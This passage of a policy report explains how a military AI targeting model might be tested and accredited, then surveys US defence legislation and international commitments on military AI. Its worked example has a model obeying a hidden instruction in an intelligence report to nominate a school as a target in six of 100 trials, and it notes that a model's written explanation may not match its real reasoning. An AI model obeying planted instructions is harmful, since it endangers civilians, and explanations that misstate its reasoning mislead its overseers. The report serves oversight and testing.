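In the accuracy test, 12 of every 1,000 buildings that version 5 nominates are civilian, compared with 30 for version 4 and 35 for human analysts. But when testers give the model a report with a hidden instruction to nominate a school, it does so in six of 100 trials. Engineers add a filter, and the testers repeat both the attacks and the accuracy test because the filter may have changed other answers. The repair causes no delay because accreditation is still under way.

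For the exercise, testers mix 40 known errors into a list of genuine nominations. The staff catch 30 of them when they have five minutes per target, but only ten when they have 90 seconds. At those rates, three civilian buildings per 1,000 nominations would get past review at the slower pace and nine at the faster one. If the staff caught 80% of version 4's errors in five minutes, six per 1,000 nominations would get past them. Version 5 would then be safer than version 4 at the same pace, but more dangerous if the staff used it to spend only 90 seconds per target.

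The centre therefore clears version 5 on condition that someone spends at least five minutes on each target. On a day with 1,000 targets, that takes seven people working 12-hour shifts. The testers also switch the model off halfway through the exercise, and the staff return to version 4 within ten minutes.

During the trial, version 5 runs on the live network, but the cell acts only on version 4's nominations and investigates any differences between the two lists. From day 31, the cell uses version 5 for military sites far from towns. It starts using version 5 for sites in towns a month later if checks on a random sample of strikes find no new kind of error. Staff report any mistake to the repository so other cells can look for the same fault.

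Done one after another, these steps would take 52 days. Overlapping them cuts the total to 30, almost exactly Hegseth's target. If accreditation took 180 days, the testers would finish everything except the trial by day 20 and then wait for the security office. The trial would add only ten days to the 180. Kane and Chaudhry are therefore right to look for time savings in accreditation rather than in capability tests.

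The timetable assumes that the centre already has staff, an isolated network and past cases with known answers. If it doesn't, just collecting the cases could take months. If version 5 had failed the accuracy test, the cell would have kept version 4.

### What Congress ordered for fiscal 2026

The defence act for fiscal year 2026 created three bodies that could do some of this work.

| Body | Task | Deadline to set it up |
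|---|---|---|
| Sandbox task force | Promote isolated computing environments where staff can try out and test AI | 1 April 2026 |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Write policy for evaluating and governing the most advanced AI | 1 April 2026 |
| Cross-functional team | Develop a standard way to assess models | 1 June 2026 |

Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that none of the three existed. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign of the steering committee by 30 June, but they noted that the law does not require the Pentagon to announce it.

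The team would be slow even if it met its deadlines. Its assessment framework is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems, so a model in use when the act passed could go two years without an assessment. "Major" means at least 500 users a year, so a specialised targeting model with 50 users could escape the mandatory assessment, even though its mistakes might kill people. Congress told the team to set levels of assessment according to the risk of each use, which is close to Courtney's idea, but it let the Pentagon define those levels.

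The steering committee has no staff or budget of its own and may meet only three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. In March, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Hegseth for a briefing on the committee's plans. Basumallik and colleagues think that sustained interest from even one member of Congress could improve its chances.

Earlier defence acts require the Pentagon to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and to report to Congress every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. If the Pentagon revised the directive in September without announcing it, those committees should know.

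### The fiscal 2027 act and the new Congress

The House and Senate committees took different approaches in their June drafts for fiscal 2027. The House draft would extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that can "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive would then cover most targeting software, which it currently does not. The extension alone would not determine which tests the software must pass, and the Pentagon would have a year to write the policy.

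Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change". He said human planners with different expertise check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI reached its decision. Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, supported oversight but warned that controls could make the military miss opportunities. He expected it to be hard to loosen restrictions promptly as the technology improves. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to reconsider them. However, a deadlocked Congress would let useful protections lapse.

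Besides the fail-safes and the repository, the more detailed Senate draft would require records of the data and logic behind each target selection. Recording the logic is harder than storing the data, which is easy, because a language model's written explanation may not match the real reason for its answer. The draft would also have the operational testing office check that systems work against an enemy who adapts, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

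These rules largely follow a bill from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the committee's Republican majority accepted them into its draft. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*).

Other Democrats introduced bills that month. In the U.S. Senate's *S. 4697* (2026), Adam Schiff proposed design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), covers the Pentagon's use of AI more broadly. Both went to the Armed Services Committee.

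The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on that version and its own June draft. The House and Senate each released a version that day, and some differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The June draft's rules on AI will bind the Pentagon only if the final law includes them.

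The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has several sections on testing. One covers deputy directors for the operational testing office and the availability of its annual reports, which the Pentagon had removed from its website. Others cover a repository for test and evaluation, regional test hubs, and an alternative testing route for certain programmes. The act also includes a pilot programme on data security for AI systems. The hubs could give independent testers somewhere to work, but they would not by themselves require models to pass a test before being fielded.

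Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. They will then choose the committee chairs, who can call hearings and issue subpoenas. The steering committee's report is due that month, so they could soon ask whether the three bodies exist. They could also fund test centres through the spending bills and use stronger rules as the starting point for the fiscal 2028 defence bill.

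Congress can also penalize missed deadlines. Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate draft restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Congress could impose a similar restriction until the evaluation team starts work.

President Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Congress overrode his veto of the defence act for fiscal 2021, but only because many Republicans joined in. New safeguards will therefore probably need Republican votes, and the June drafts suggest some are available.

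### Commitments between states

Agreements between states could ease the pressure to hurry, because a country loses less by testing its weapons if its rivals test theirs too, though the main efforts so far are not binding.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. They agreed to test military AI rigorously for well-defined uses and to be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. China and Russia had not endorsed it, so the declaration does little to restrain the rivals that worry American officials most.

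China has taken part in the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, but support for the summits' documents has weakened. Both China and the United States joined the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the document from the second, in Seoul in 2024, and neither country signed the one from the third, in Spain in February 2026.

States have also discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The talks could lead to a binding treaty, but they require consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Any treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the talks concern weapons rather than the decision-support software that armies already use to choose targets.

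Checking compliance would be difficult even with a treaty. Inspectors would find it harder to tell whether a rival tested a model before putting it on a secret network than to count its missiles. An army still benefits from testing its own targeting software when its rivals don't test theirs, because it finds errors that would have led it to hit its own troops or civilians, or to waste weapons.
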